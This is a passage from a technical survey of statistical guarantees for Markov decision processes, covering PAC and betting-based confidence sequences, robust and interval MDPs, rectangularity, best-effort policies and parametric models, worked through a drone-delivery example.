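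Linearly updating intervals have no PAC guarantee even in a stable environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them with PAC intervals and single estimates. All three converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but only PAC intervals offer a guarantee after a finite number of trials. The formula for linearly updating intervals doesn't include a permitted error, and their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the random error of an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. If the true success rate of a leg is 0.95 and the operator enters 1,000 flights at once, the interval contains 0.95 less than half the time. With more data, it contains 0.95 even less often, although both ends approach that value.

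*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) describes these intervals as tighter in practice "while remaining sound", which seems inconsistent with that calculation. The discrepancy may arise because experiments usually test only the weaker claim that a policy does at least as well in reality as the model guarantees. That claim depends mostly on the lower ends of the success intervals, and in the example the lower end is at or below 0.95 about nine times in ten. This rate is useful in practice, but nobody chose it as a confidence level, and it falls as N grows.

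The 2022 paper also has a mistake in its printed formula for PAC intervals. The formula divides the half-width h by the number of transitions, but the union bound requires dividing the permitted error g by that number instead. Intervals computed from the printed formula become narrower as the model grows, when they should become wider, so they do not have the guarantee the paper states.

### Looking at the data more than once

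The drone's guarantees also assume that the operator decided on 50 and 1,000 flights before seeing how they went. Researchers usually write programs that instead simulate the system for a while, build an interval MDP and compute bounds on the best achievable probability. If the bounds are too far apart, the program collects more samples and tries again. For example, *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) estimates the long-run average reward of an unknown system in this way.

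In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues pointed out that most published procedures of this kind allow the full permitted error probability again each time they look at the data. A 95 percent interval misses the true value at most 5 percent of the time at any one sample size fixed in advance, but the chance of at least one miss increases with every look. If an interval misses exactly 5 percent of the time at each look, five looks at equally spaced sample sizes raise that chance to about 14 percent. Kueffner and colleagues name six papers whose correctness proofs fail for this reason, including those by Agarwal and colleagues and Suilen and colleagues.

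A procedure that stops as soon as its interval is narrow enough can end on an interval that misses the true value. A Clopper–Pearson interval, for instance, is narrower when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1, so a lucky streak of deliveries makes the procedure stop early, when its estimate is too high. Budde and colleagues had already warned that, for this reason, checking after every sample makes a sound interval unsound.

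The width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on the number of samples, so a procedure that uses it to estimate a single probability stops at a predictable time, and stopping doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Kueffner and colleagues' counterexample needs two probabilities. Suppose the drone's flight has two legs, of which the first succeeds with probability p and the second always succeeds. The procedure samples the first leg many times but the second so rarely that the second leg's interval still runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two intervals gives bounds of 0 and U for the whole flight, where U is the upper end of the first leg's interval. If the user asked for bounds less than p apart, the procedure stops as soon as U drops below p, at which point the first leg's interval excludes the true value.

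The interval is certain to exclude the true probability eventually. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the error of an observed frequency exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√N infinitely often as N grows, and Hoeffding's half-width is such a multiple. The procedure therefore stops with probability 1, and its answer is always wrong, even though each interval considered alone has 95 percent confidence.

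The example is contrived, since the requested precision equals the unknown probability and the wait could be extremely long. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the existing programs based on Hoeffding's bound reliably fail, which they attribute to the bound being conservative. The published numbers may well be right, but their stated confidence is no longer proven. The Clopper–Pearson interval is tighter, so programs that switch to it without changing anything else have a smaller margin of safety. Kueffner and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by the statistician Frey, which shows that repeated checks with this interval give less than the stated confidence for some settings.

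An analyst who receives a fixed set of records and analyses it once does not have this problem, because a single analysis uses the permitted error only once. The drone's figures of 0.70 and 0.81 depend on this condition and would not be valid if the operator had kept flying until the guarantee looked good enough. However, a fixed data set may give bounds that are too wide to be useful, with no way to narrow them.

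### Guarantees that hold at every look

The simplest repair is to divide the permitted error among the looks as well as among the transitions. A method that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published in 2019 gives half of the error to the first look, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds the limit. It is the only earlier sound approach that Kueffner and colleagues know of. But halving reduces each look's share so quickly that the intervals cannot shrink to zero if the looks are evenly spaced. If an operator looked after every 100 flights and halved the error each time, the half-width of a Hoeffding interval would never fall below 0.059. To avoid this, the looks have to move further and further apart, or the error has to shrink more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/i² at the i-th look.

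Dividing the error in this way treats each look as a separate experiment, although most of the data are the same as at the previous look. A confidence sequence, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, takes advantage of this overlap. It gives one interval for each sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 1 − g.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is through betting. For every candidate value q of the success probability, imagine a gambler who starts with one euro and bets that q is wrong. Before each flight, the gambler uses the earlier flights to predict the probability of success, u. A success multiplies the gambler's money by u/q, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If q is the true probability, the average multiplier is

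q × u/q + (1 − q) × (1 − u)/(1 − q) = u + (1 − u) = 1

so the game is fair. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair game ever turns one euro into 1/g euros is at most g. The operator can therefore discard any q whose gambler reaches 1/g. The true value survives forever with probability at least 1 − g, and the values that remain after each flight form the interval.

For the drone, g is again 0.05/3, so the operator discards a value once its gambler has 60 euros. If the gamblers predict success with probability (k + 1)/(N + 2) after k successes in N flights, the same data as before give these lower bounds:

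| Method | Short route | Each long leg | Long route | Allows repeated looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 | no |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.87 | no |
| Betting | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.84 | yes |

The betting bounds remain valid even if the operator checks them after every flight and stops at any time. They are still tighter than Hoeffding's bounds for a single look, but looser than the Clopper–Pearson bounds because they allow repeated checks.

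Kueffner and colleagues built several confidence sequences into a new tool. It divides the permitted error among the state-action pairs at the outset, then updates its bounds during sampling without first building a complete interval MDP. This lets it direct the next simulation towards the actions that currently look most promising. Value iteration needs only the average value of the next state in each update, so their most efficient variant applies the betting method directly to that average instead of estimating individual probabilities. It does not have to divide the error among the possible next states, which helps most when there are many of them.

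The tool's evaluation compared 20 methods on standard benchmark models whose transitions were known but whose probabilities were not. Each experiment was repeated ten times, with a limit of two minutes per run, to measure how many samples a method needed to reach the required precision. A method's score is the number of samples it needed divided by the number the best method needed on the same model, averaged over all models. The variant that bets on the average scored 1.3, and the 2019 method scored 50.

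The claim that the new approach needs 50 times fewer samples on average comes from a comparison with Kueffner and colleagues' reimplementation of the 2019 method. They rewrote it because a bug in the original code kept it from dividing the permitted error properly. The 2019 method also spaces its checks a thousand times further apart than the similar schemes in the test, so it can keep collecting samples long after it has enough. Conventional changes close much of the gap. The old cycle of sampling, building a model and solving it scored 5.9 with Clopper–Pearson intervals, more frequent checks and a slower division of the error. Confidence sequences and the new order of work account for the remaining factor of about 4.5. For the drone's operator, that could mean 1,000 test flights instead of 4,500.

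## How is a policy found that works for every model the data allow?

The guarantees of 0.70 for the drone's short route and 0.81 for its long route were easy to compute, because the worst case was the lower end of every success interval. In a larger model, an action may lead to dozens of states, and the worst-case probabilities depend on how well the system can do from each state. That depends on the policy it follows from there, so an algorithm has to find the policy and its worst case together.

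The general model for this task is the robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP. It has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. An interval MDP is one kind of robust MDP. A policy's robust value is its performance in the worst model of the set, and a robust-optimal policy maximizes this value. The first paper on robust MDPs appeared in 1973, but research did not grow quickly until the mid-2000s, according to Grand-Clément's (2026) lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*.

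### A game against nature

Researchers describe the problem as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called nature. The agent chooses actions to maximize the probability of success, and nature chooses transition probabilities from the uncertainty set to minimize it. In an interval MDP, the two take turns. The agent picks an action a in state s, nature picks a distribution over next states that satisfies the intervals for s and a, and the next state is drawn from that distribution.

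The best guarantee available from each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of ( min over distributions p in U(s, a) of [ sum over next states s′ of p(s′) × V(s′) ] )

Here U(s, a) is the set of distributions nature may choose from, and V is 1 in target states and 0 in bad ones. Robust value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly, and differs from ordinary value iteration only in the minimum.

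On the drone's interval MDP, the first round gives the waypoint a value of 0.90 and the start a value of 0.70, from the short route. The second round raises the start's value to 0.81, from the long route, and further rounds change nothing.

An ordinary MDP is a robust MDP whose uncertainty set has one member, so robust value iteration can also stop too early on the models where ordinary value iteration did.

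Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an optimistic value, the best that any policy could achieve in the most favourable model. If the true model lies in the uncertainty set, the highest achievable probability of success is between the two values. For the drone they are 0.81 and 1, and the operator can use the gap to judge how much there might be to gain from more test flights.

### Finding the worst distribution by sorting

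The minimisation inside the equation is called the inner problem. It has to be solved for every action in every state in every round, so solving it must be fast. For intervals, sorting is enough to solve it.

Suppose the drone approaches the pad in gusty weather and may land, crash, or have to hover and try again. Robust value iteration has so far assigned these outcomes the values 1, 0 and 0.6. The algorithm first gives every outcome its lower bound, for a total of 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.65, which leaves a probability of 0.35 to distribute. It then raises the outcomes to their upper bounds, from worst to best, until no probability is left. The crash gets another 0.15, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.2. Hovering could get another 0.3, but only 0.2 remains, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Landing stays at 0.5.

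| Next state | Value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Hovering | 0.6 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Pad | 1 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected value | | | 0.68 | 0.89 |

No other distribution within the intervals is worse, because any change would have to move probability from a lower-valued outcome to a higher-valued one. The same procedure in the opposite order gives the best case. Using only the lower bounds would give 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56, which is too pessimistic because the three lower bounds don't add up to 1.

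The algorithm has to sort the outcomes again in each round because their order can change as their values change. A similar method works for the L1 ball, which limits the total deviation from the observed frequencies. Nature moves as much probability as the ball allows to the worst outcome, taking it from the best outcomes first.

Other standard methods for MDPs are harder to extend to the robust case. Robust policy iteration computes the worst case for one policy, improves the policy against it and repeats until nothing changes. Suilen and colleagues report in their 2024 survey that it seems to be the preferred method because it solves fewer inner problems, but they know of no extensive experiments that confirm this. Grand-Clément expects it to need more computation, since every iteration has to solve a whole MDP for nature. Linear programming, which solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time,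 has no practical counterpart for robust MDPs. The obvious extension is not convex, and one exact linear program in Grand-Clément's notes needs variables for every deterministic policy, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰ in a model with 100 states and two actions.

### Which probabilities nature may choose separately

In the robust Bellman equation, nature solves a separate problem for each state and action. This is correct only if nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for the others, an assumption called rectangularity. Suilen and colleagues explain it with a small model. In state 0, action a leads to state 1 with probability x, and action b leads to state 1 with probability y. In state 2, the only action leads back to state 0 with probability z.

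| Uncertainty set | x | y | z | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | (s, a)-rectangular |
| U2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2x | 0.1 to 0.9 | s-rectangular |
| U3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2x | x | non-rectangular |

In U1 nature chooses all three numbers independently. This is an interval MDP, and every interval MDP is (s, a)-rectangular. In U2 the two actions in state 0 share an unknown, so nature has to choose x and y together, but state 2 remains independent. In U3 nature's choice in state 0 also fixes its choice in state 2.

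Ignoring such a link is safe but can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a steady wind helps the drone on one leg of the long route exactly as much as it hinders it on the other. The legs then succeed with probabilities 0.95 + d and 0.95 − d, for some unknown d between −0.049 and 0.049. Their product is 0.95² − d², which is never below 0.900, so the long route meets the requirement of 0.9. An interval MDP can't express that the legs share d, so it allows both to have their lowest success probability at once and guarantees only 0.81.

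Keeping the link makes the problem much harder in general. Once the agent's policy is fixed, only nature has choices left. If the set is rectangular, nature's problem is an ordinary MDP whose "actions" in each state are the available distributions. Without rectangularity, this reduction no longer works, and computing the worst case of a single policy can be NP-hard.

Grand-Clément presents a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through n towns joined by one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. In the robust MDP, each town is a state with a single action, nature chooses the probabilities of the roads, and every visit to the home town earns a reward of 1. The probabilities on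 the roads into each town must also add up to 1, which links the states.

Under this condition, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. Nature lowers the agent's reward by delaying each visit, and because of discounting, a fixed delay of n steps lowers it more than a random delay with the same average. So nature can push the total reward down to 1/(1 − γⁿ), where γ is the discount factor, only if the system returns home after exactly n steps every time, which requires a round trip through all the towns. Computing the worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a trip exists, even though the agent has no decisions to make and the uncertainty set is convex. If the condition on incoming roads is dropped, the set becomes rectangular and the problem is easy.

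### How much memory and randomness a policy needs

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 how the difficulty depends on the uncertainty set. The table below follows the survey's summary of their results, which apply to discounted rewards and an environment that stays the same over time. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

| Uncertainty set | Policies that suffice | Computing a policy's worst case |
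|---|---|---|
| Convex, (s, a)-rectangular | memoryless, deterministic | polynomial |
| Convex, s-rectangular | memoryless, randomised | polynomial |
| Convex, non-rectangular | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, (s, a)-rectangular | memoryless, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, s-rectangular | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |
| Non-convex, non-rectangular | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |

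The first row covers interval MDPs, which are popular because the simplest policies are enough and the computation is fast. "NP-hard" describes the hardest sets in a class, and other sets in the class can be easier. For example, if each state and action has a short list of candidate distributions, the set is not convex, but the inner problem only requires trying each candidate.

Randomising helps when two actions share an unknown. In an example from the survey, action a leads to an outcome worth 50 with probability x and otherwise to one worth 100. Action b has the two probabilities swapped, and x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent always takes a, nature sets x to 0.9 and the agent gets 55 on average. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, it gets 75 on average whatever x is. The coin helps only if nature has to fix x before seeing the result of the toss. If nature sees the action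 first, it can choose 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b, and the agent again gets 55 on average. Methods for s-rectangular sets assume that nature doesn't see the latest action, and Suilen and colleagues note that papers often leave this assumption unstated.

An optimal policy can require choosing actions with irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives a model with two states and two actions, described using only simple fractions, in which the only optimal policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Exact fractions made linear programming work on the 20-step model, but they cannot represent this policy.

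Memory helps when the agent can find out which model it is in. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a drone that flies repeatedly from a depot to one of two roofs, only one of which can receive parcels. The working roof is fixed before the first flight. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin before each flight, and its deliveries are worth 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. With memory, the drone can toss a coin once, see whether the parcel arrived and then always fly to the right roof, which raises the value to 4.29.

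This uncertainty set isn't convex because it has only two members. If nature could also choose any mixture of the two, it would choose the one in which each roof works half the time. The drone would then learn nothing useful from experience, and flipping a coin would again be optimal. In a convex rectangular set, nature can always choose a mixture that makes experience useless, so memoryless policies suffice.

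### When the environment may change along the way

In the roof example, nature chooses the working roof once, which the literature calls static uncertainty. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature may choose again at every step, so the working roof can change between flights. Memory then does not help, and the best policy earns 2.37 instead of 4.29.

The distinction does not affect the robust value for (s, a)-rectangular sets. Suilen and colleagues credit this result to Iyengar, who proved it for memoryless players, and Grand-Clément's notes extend it to players with memory. They also show that the two kinds of uncertainty coincide for s-rectangular sets that are convex and closed. An interval MDP's guarantee therefore still holds if the wind changes from one leg to the next, as long as every probability stays within its interval. However, the formulas that turn flight records into intervals assume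 constant rates, so an operator who expects the wind to change needs some other reason to believe the intervals are wide enough.

Dynamic uncertainty can also make a non-rectangular set behave like a rectangular one. If nature can choose again after seeing the current state, its choice in one state no longer restricts its choice in another. The drone's guaranteed success rate was 0.900 because d was the same on both legs, so a wind that hindered it on one leg helped it on the other. If the wind can turn while the drone is at the waypoint, it can hinder the drone on both legs, and the guarantee drops back to 0.81. Whether rectangularity is too pessimistic therefore depends partly on how quickly the environment can change.

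### Are there good alternatives to rectangular sets?

According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular. With many samples, for example, the most efficient region around the estimated probabilities is an ellipsoid, which excludes the corners where many estimates are badly wrong at once. The paper presents a method that improves the policy step by step and is guaranteed to find a global optimum. Because the problem is NP-hard, no such method can be fast on every model unless P = NP.

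Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that dynamic programming, the state-by-state approach behind value iteration, works for every choice of rewards only when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular or (s, a)-rectangular. For other sets, Grand-Clément's notes show that the robust Bellman equation still has a solution and that value iteration converges to it. But this solution is for a larger, rectangular set, so it may understate the true guarantee. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) overstates the difficulty when it says that these other sets have no Bellman operator whose iteration converges.

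R-rectangularity was proposed as a way to make the set of models less pessimistic. It builds all transition probabilities from a few shared factors that can vary independently. Dynamic programming can handle such a set if rewards don't depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément and colleagues found that in this case each policy has the same worst-case value as it would under some rectangular set, so the added detail doesn't reduce the pessimism. Their theorem rules out only a method that works for all rewards, so a particular model with shared unknowns may still have an efficient solution.

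The survey found in 2024 that PRISM and Storm could both handle basic interval MDPs, but that there were few general-purpose tools for other robust MDPs.

### Weather does not plot against a drone

In these games, nature responds to the agent's policy with the choice that is worst for it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) points out that real wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy, so reasoning only about the worst case may be too conservative.

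The guarantee holds despite this objection. A policy with a robust value of 0.81 succeeds with at least that probability in every model of the set, including the one that describes the actual weather. Taking the minimum covers all the models at once without assuming that the weather is adversarial. The objection does apply to the choice of policy, because an algorithm that considers only the worst model may pass over a policy that has the same robust value and performs better in the other models.

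Abate and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first state, one action leads to the second state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown and lies between 0 and 0.5. Only the second state gives a reward. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and neither action yields any reward, so every policy is robust-optimal, and an algorithm that compares only worst cases may choose either action. But the second action is better for every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, it yields 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first.

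To rule out such choices, Abate and colleagues borrow the concept of dominance from game theory. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model of the uncertainty set and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for policies that are both robust-optimal and best-effort, and prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has one. The definition doesn't require assigning probabilities to the models, so it avoids the dispute over whether lack of knowledge can be expressed as a distribution.

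Their algorithm finds such a policy by breaking ties in up to four steps:

1. Find all robust-optimal policies. If there is only one, it is best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would also be robust-optimal.
2. Among those that remain, keep the policies with the highest value in the best case. If only one is left, it is best-effort for a similar reason.
3. Pick one of the remaining policies and compute its worst and best models. In each state, keep the actions whose value rises fastest as the probabilities move away from the worst model towards the best.
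4. If there is still a tie, keep the actions whose value falls most slowly as the probabilities move back from the best model towards the worst.

Any policy that remains after all four steps can be used. The slopes are informative because a policy's value is one linear function divided by another if the probabilities vary in only one state. Along the line from the worst model to the best, the two end values and one slope completely determine such a function. The main theorem extends this result to the whole uncertainty set if the line passes through the set's interior, and the paper treats the remaining cases separately.

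The second step runs robust value iteration again, using only the actions left after the first. Computing the slopes requires solving a system of linear equations for every state and action, and the worst-case bound on this computation grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on grids in which a robot tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. For each direction the robot has two actions, one that slips with a fixed probability p and one whose slipping probability lies anywhere between a smaller number q and p. Both have the same worst case, but only the second is best-effort. PRISM tended to return whichever action came first in the model file. On the largest grid, with 10,000 states, it returned the best-effort action in 21 percent of states when that action came second and in 85 percent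 when it came first. After a second run for the best case, it returned the best-effort action in every state in every test. The extra run roughly doubled the computing time on small grids, from about two seconds to four, but added only about 11 percent on the largest.

A second experiment used s-rectangular versions of the grids and the authors' own simple implementation. Either the best-case run or the slopes was enough by itself to find a best-effort policy. On 900 states, with the order of the actions chosen at random, plain robust value iteration took 163 seconds, the version with slopes took 172 and the version with the best-case run took 274. The slopes added little time at this size, but the experiments didn't test them on larger models, where the fourth power could matter. The grids were also designed to contain a tie in every direction, so they show that the method works, but not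 how often real models need it.

The best-effort criterion helps only when several policies tie as robust-optimal. The drone's long route is its only robust-optimal choice, so it is automatically best-effort, even though the short route may well deliver more often. Exact ties are unlikely when each action's interval comes from its own test flights. If there are several best-effort policies, the algorithm chooses among them by their best case, which may be as unrepresentative as the worst. Abate and colleagues suggest considering policies that are only nearly robust-optimal as the next step. A designer could then give up a little of the guarantee for much better performance in the other models, but would have to decide how much to give up.

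## How much does knowledge of the system's structure save?

An interval MDP treats every transition probability as a separate unknown, but engineers often know that several of them have a common cause. The same rotors carry the drone over both legs of the long route, and a radio channel may lose messages at the same rate whatever they contain. If this knowledge is correct, it can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

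A parametric MDP can express knowledge of the system's structure. It has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but its transition probabilities are formulas, usually polynomials, in a few unknown parameters. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) gives each parameter a closed interval of valid values. Choosing a value for every parameter turns the model into an ordinary MDP. If both legs of the long route have the same unknown reliability r, each leg succeeds with probability r and ends in a crash with probability 1 − r, so a delivery by that route succeeds with probability r².

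### Pooling the flights

Using a shared r for both legs, a technique called parameter tying, turns the 1,000 flights on each leg into 2,000 trials of the same event, with 1,900 successes. The model then has only two unknowns, r and the short route's success rate, so each interval gets a permitted error of 0.05/2 instead of 0.05/3. Hoeffding's half-width for r is sqrt(4.38/4000) = 0.033, which gives a lower bound of 0.917 for r. The guaranteed value of the long route rises from 0.81 to 0.84 with no extra flights.

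*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) measures how much pooling saves when the only data are a fixed log and the policy that produced it. The task is to compute a new policy that, with high confidence, performs at most slightly worse than the old one and preferably better. A standard algorithm departs from the old policy only for actions with enough recorded trials, 200 in most of the experiments. Pooled counts reach that threshold much sooner. In a grid world and a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm needed less than a hundredth as much data with pooling as without it.

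Pooling also spreads mistakes, because an estimate that is wrong by chance affects every action that shares the parameter. In the worst of 1,024 repetitions, the new policy fell further below the old one with pooling than without. These losses stayed within the guaranteed limit, and raising the threshold to 1,000 trials suppressed them in rock-paper-scissors.

Engelen and colleagues also found a way to rule out some actions without any data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee from the same state even in the worst case, no optimal policy uses that action, so its probabilities need not be estimated. Discarding such actions reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude in two of the five test environments. A more exact test, which reasons about the polynomials, proved impractical. One solver took six hours to determine that it could not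 discard a single action, and another stopped without an answer after twelve hours.

### From intervals to a region of parameters

Pooling requires two transitions to have the same formula. Schnitzer and colleagues developed a method for transitions that share parameters but have different formulas. Their example is a Mars rover that communicates with its controller over two unreliable channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and v₁ and v₂ are known numbers that depend on the position. Data on whether messages get through at one position can therefore help estimate the probability at another, even if the two positions have different formulas, because both probabilities depend on θ₁ and θ₂.

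The drone example illustrates the method with one parameter. Suppose engineers know that the short route is exactly 1.6 times as likely to end in a crash as one leg of the long route. If c is the crash probability of a leg, each leg succeeds with probability 1 − c and the short route succeeds with probability 1 − 1.6c.

The method first pools the counts for identical formulas and computes a confidence interval for each distinct formula. At 95 percent confidence overall, the legs' success rate is between 0.917 and 0.983, and the short route's is between 0.71 and 1. Each interval then becomes a constraint on the parameters, a step that Schnitzer and colleagues call projection into parameter space. The legs' interval restricts c to between 0.017 and 0.083, and the short route's restricts it to at most 0.18. The values that satisfy every constraint form the confidence region, which here runs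 from 0.017 to 0.083. This region contains the true parameters if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, so the 95 percent confidence applies to it too.

The short route's guaranteed value is now 1 − 1.6 × 0.083 = 0.87, up from 0.71, and almost all the data behind it come from flights on the long route. This exceeds the long route's 0.84, so the operator switches back to the short route. The short route is better for every c below 0.4, because 1 − 1.6c is then greater than (1 − c)². The data are therefore enough to choose the route, even though they leave c uncertain by a factor of five.

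### Making the region solvable

With several parameters and linear formulas, the confidence region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The set of MDPs it describes is usually not rectangular, so finding a robust policy for it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace it with larger, rectangular sets. Enlarging the set keeps the guarantee valid but can lower its value. They propose three versions, which differ in how much of the region's shape they keep:

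| Version | What nature may choose | Preparation | Work in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by action | a point of the region, separately for each state and action | little, or a list of the region's corners | a linear program for each state and action |
| Formula by formula | any probability within each formula's range over the region | two linear programs per formula | sorting, as in any interval MDP |
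| Parameter by parameter | any probability within each formula's range over a box around the region | two linear programs per parameter | sorting, as in any interval MDP |

The action-by-action set lies inside the formula-by-formula set, which lies inside the set given by the pooled intervals. The parameter-by-parameter set is always at least as large as the formula-by-formula set, and it can be worse than using no projection. Suppose the data fix the average of two parameters at exactly 0.5 but do not otherwise constrain either one. The smallest box around the region allows both to be 0 or both to be 1, so the range for their average grows from a single point to the interval from 0 to 1.

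All three versions let nature use different parameter values in different states, so they lose some of what the structure implies. In the earlier example of a steady wind, each would let the wind hinder the drone on both legs and so guarantee only 0.81, the same as the interval MDP, instead of 0.900. The method gains by narrowing the range of each probability.

Formulas that multiply parameters need an extra step because their constraints are nonlinear. The method replaces each product xy with a new variable z and adds four linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes, that enclose the true product. For example, the true product at x = y = 0.95 is 0.9025. The inequalities confine z to between 0.90 and 0.95 if x and y are only known to lie between 0 and 1, and to between 0.900 and 0.905 if they are known to lie between 0.9 and 1. Narrower parameter ranges give tighter envelopes, which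 can narrow the ranges again, so the program repeats the calculation until the ranges stop narrowing.

### What the structure saved in experiments

Schnitzer and colleagues built the method into PRISM and tested it on six families of models, each in three sizes. The largest model, a version of the Mars rover, has 1.7 million states and 9.6 million transitions but only six parameters. For each model, they simulated 100,000 runs with randomly chosen actions and built the uncertainty sets at 99.9 percent confidence. They then computed the lowest and highest values that each set allows for the true model's optimal policy. The table gives the gap between these two values, divided by the true value, for the largest model in each family. The total computing time in seconds is in parentheses, with a limit of two hours.

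| Model | Pooled intervals | Parameter by parameter | Formula by formula | Action by action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 0.36 (688) | 0.47 (878) | 0.12 (883) | 0.09 (4,464) |
| Betting game | 3.98 (25) | 0.15 (38) | 0.15 (53) | 0.15 (38) |
| Customer engagement | 0.15 (70) | 15.63 (58) | 0.06 (66) | 0.06 (95) |
| Mars rover | 1.42 (2,169) | 1.42 (2,554) | 0.06 (2,306) | timeout |
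| Underwater glider | 464 (53) | 0.01 (4) | 0.01 (49) | timeout |
| Two betting games at once | 3.39 (21) | 0.22 (666) | timeout | timeout |

The baseline in the first column already pools identical formulas, so the improvements come from projection alone. For the Mars rover, pooled intervals put the probability of success between 0 and 0.88, which guarantees no minimum above zero. The formula-by-formula version narrowed this to between 0.60 and 0.64 with about 6 percent more computing time. It was the best compromise in most families, but it failed on the double betting game, which has 185,209 distinct formulas and so needs about 370,000 linear programs. The parameter-by-parameter version handled that game because the game has only three parameters.

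A second experiment, on smaller models, used the uncertainty set to guide which actions to try next. The action-by-action version reached the same guarantee as pooled intervals with as few as a tenth of the runs.

The researchers also tried ellipsoidal confidence regions and report that intervals projected into parameter space consistently gave stronger guarantees. An exception in their results is the largest aircraft model, where the formula-by-formula version guaranteed 0.768 with an ellipsoid and 0.754 with intervals. The ellipsoid was looser on most other models, and its action-by-action version timed out on all of them.

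These savings are probably close to the best case. In every test, the assumed formulas were exactly right, and at most six parameters governed thousands or millions of transitions. The savings would be small for a system with nearly as many parameters as transitions.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

All the guarantees in this section depend on the formulas being correct, and the stated confidence does not account for the possibility that they are wrong. Some errors do little harm. Suppose a formula assumes that both legs of the long route succeed at the same rate, when their actual probabilities are 0.99 and 0.91. Pooling equal numbers of flights from each leg gives an estimate near 0.95, and 0.95² exceeds the true product by less than 0.002.

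The assumed ratio of 1.6 is more dangerous. Suppose the short route crashes with probability 0.15, three times as often as a leg. Then the guarantee of 0.87 is false, because the route succeeds with probability 0.85, and the operator chooses it over the long route, which succeeds with probability 0.9025. The record of 46 deliveries in 50 flights would not look suspicious, since a route with this crash rate does at least as well about one time in nine.

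The method includes a check on the assumed structure. Each interval allows some parameter values, but if no values satisfy all the intervals at once, the confidence region is empty. If the structure is correct, the region contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted error probability, so it is empty with probability at most δ. An empty region is therefore evidence against the structure at significance level δ. An ordinary interval MDP has no such check because it doesn't compare the intervals with one another.

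When the data contradict the assumed structure, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend falling back on the original intervals. Computing those intervals without pooling is safer, because pooling relies on that structure.

A region that isn't empty is much weaker evidence about the assumed ratio. With the legs' data unchanged, the drone's region becomes empty only if at least 18 of the 50 short flights crash. At a true crash rate of 0.15, this happens less than one time in a thousand. The check is weak here because the short route has so few flights, which is also why the assumed ratio raised the route's guarantee so much. An operator who wants to rely on the ratio would do better to use more test flights to check it.

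### Environments that differ from day to day

So far each parameter has had one true value, which becomes clearer with more data. Wind, however, changes from day to day, so 2,000 flights on a calm day provide little information about a stormy one. Requiring a policy to work in every possible wind may be too strict, since no policy can deliver parcels in a rare storm. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, instead ask in what proportion of environments the system can meet its specification. They treat the parameters as random, with a distribution that may be unknown as long as the analyst can draw independent samples from it.

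The simplest version of this idea is the rule of three, applied to environments instead of flights. Suppose an operator fixes a policy in advance, samples 100 environments and finds that it meets its specification in all of them. The operator can then be 95 percent confident that the policy fails in at most 3 percent of new environments. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many states or parameters the model has.

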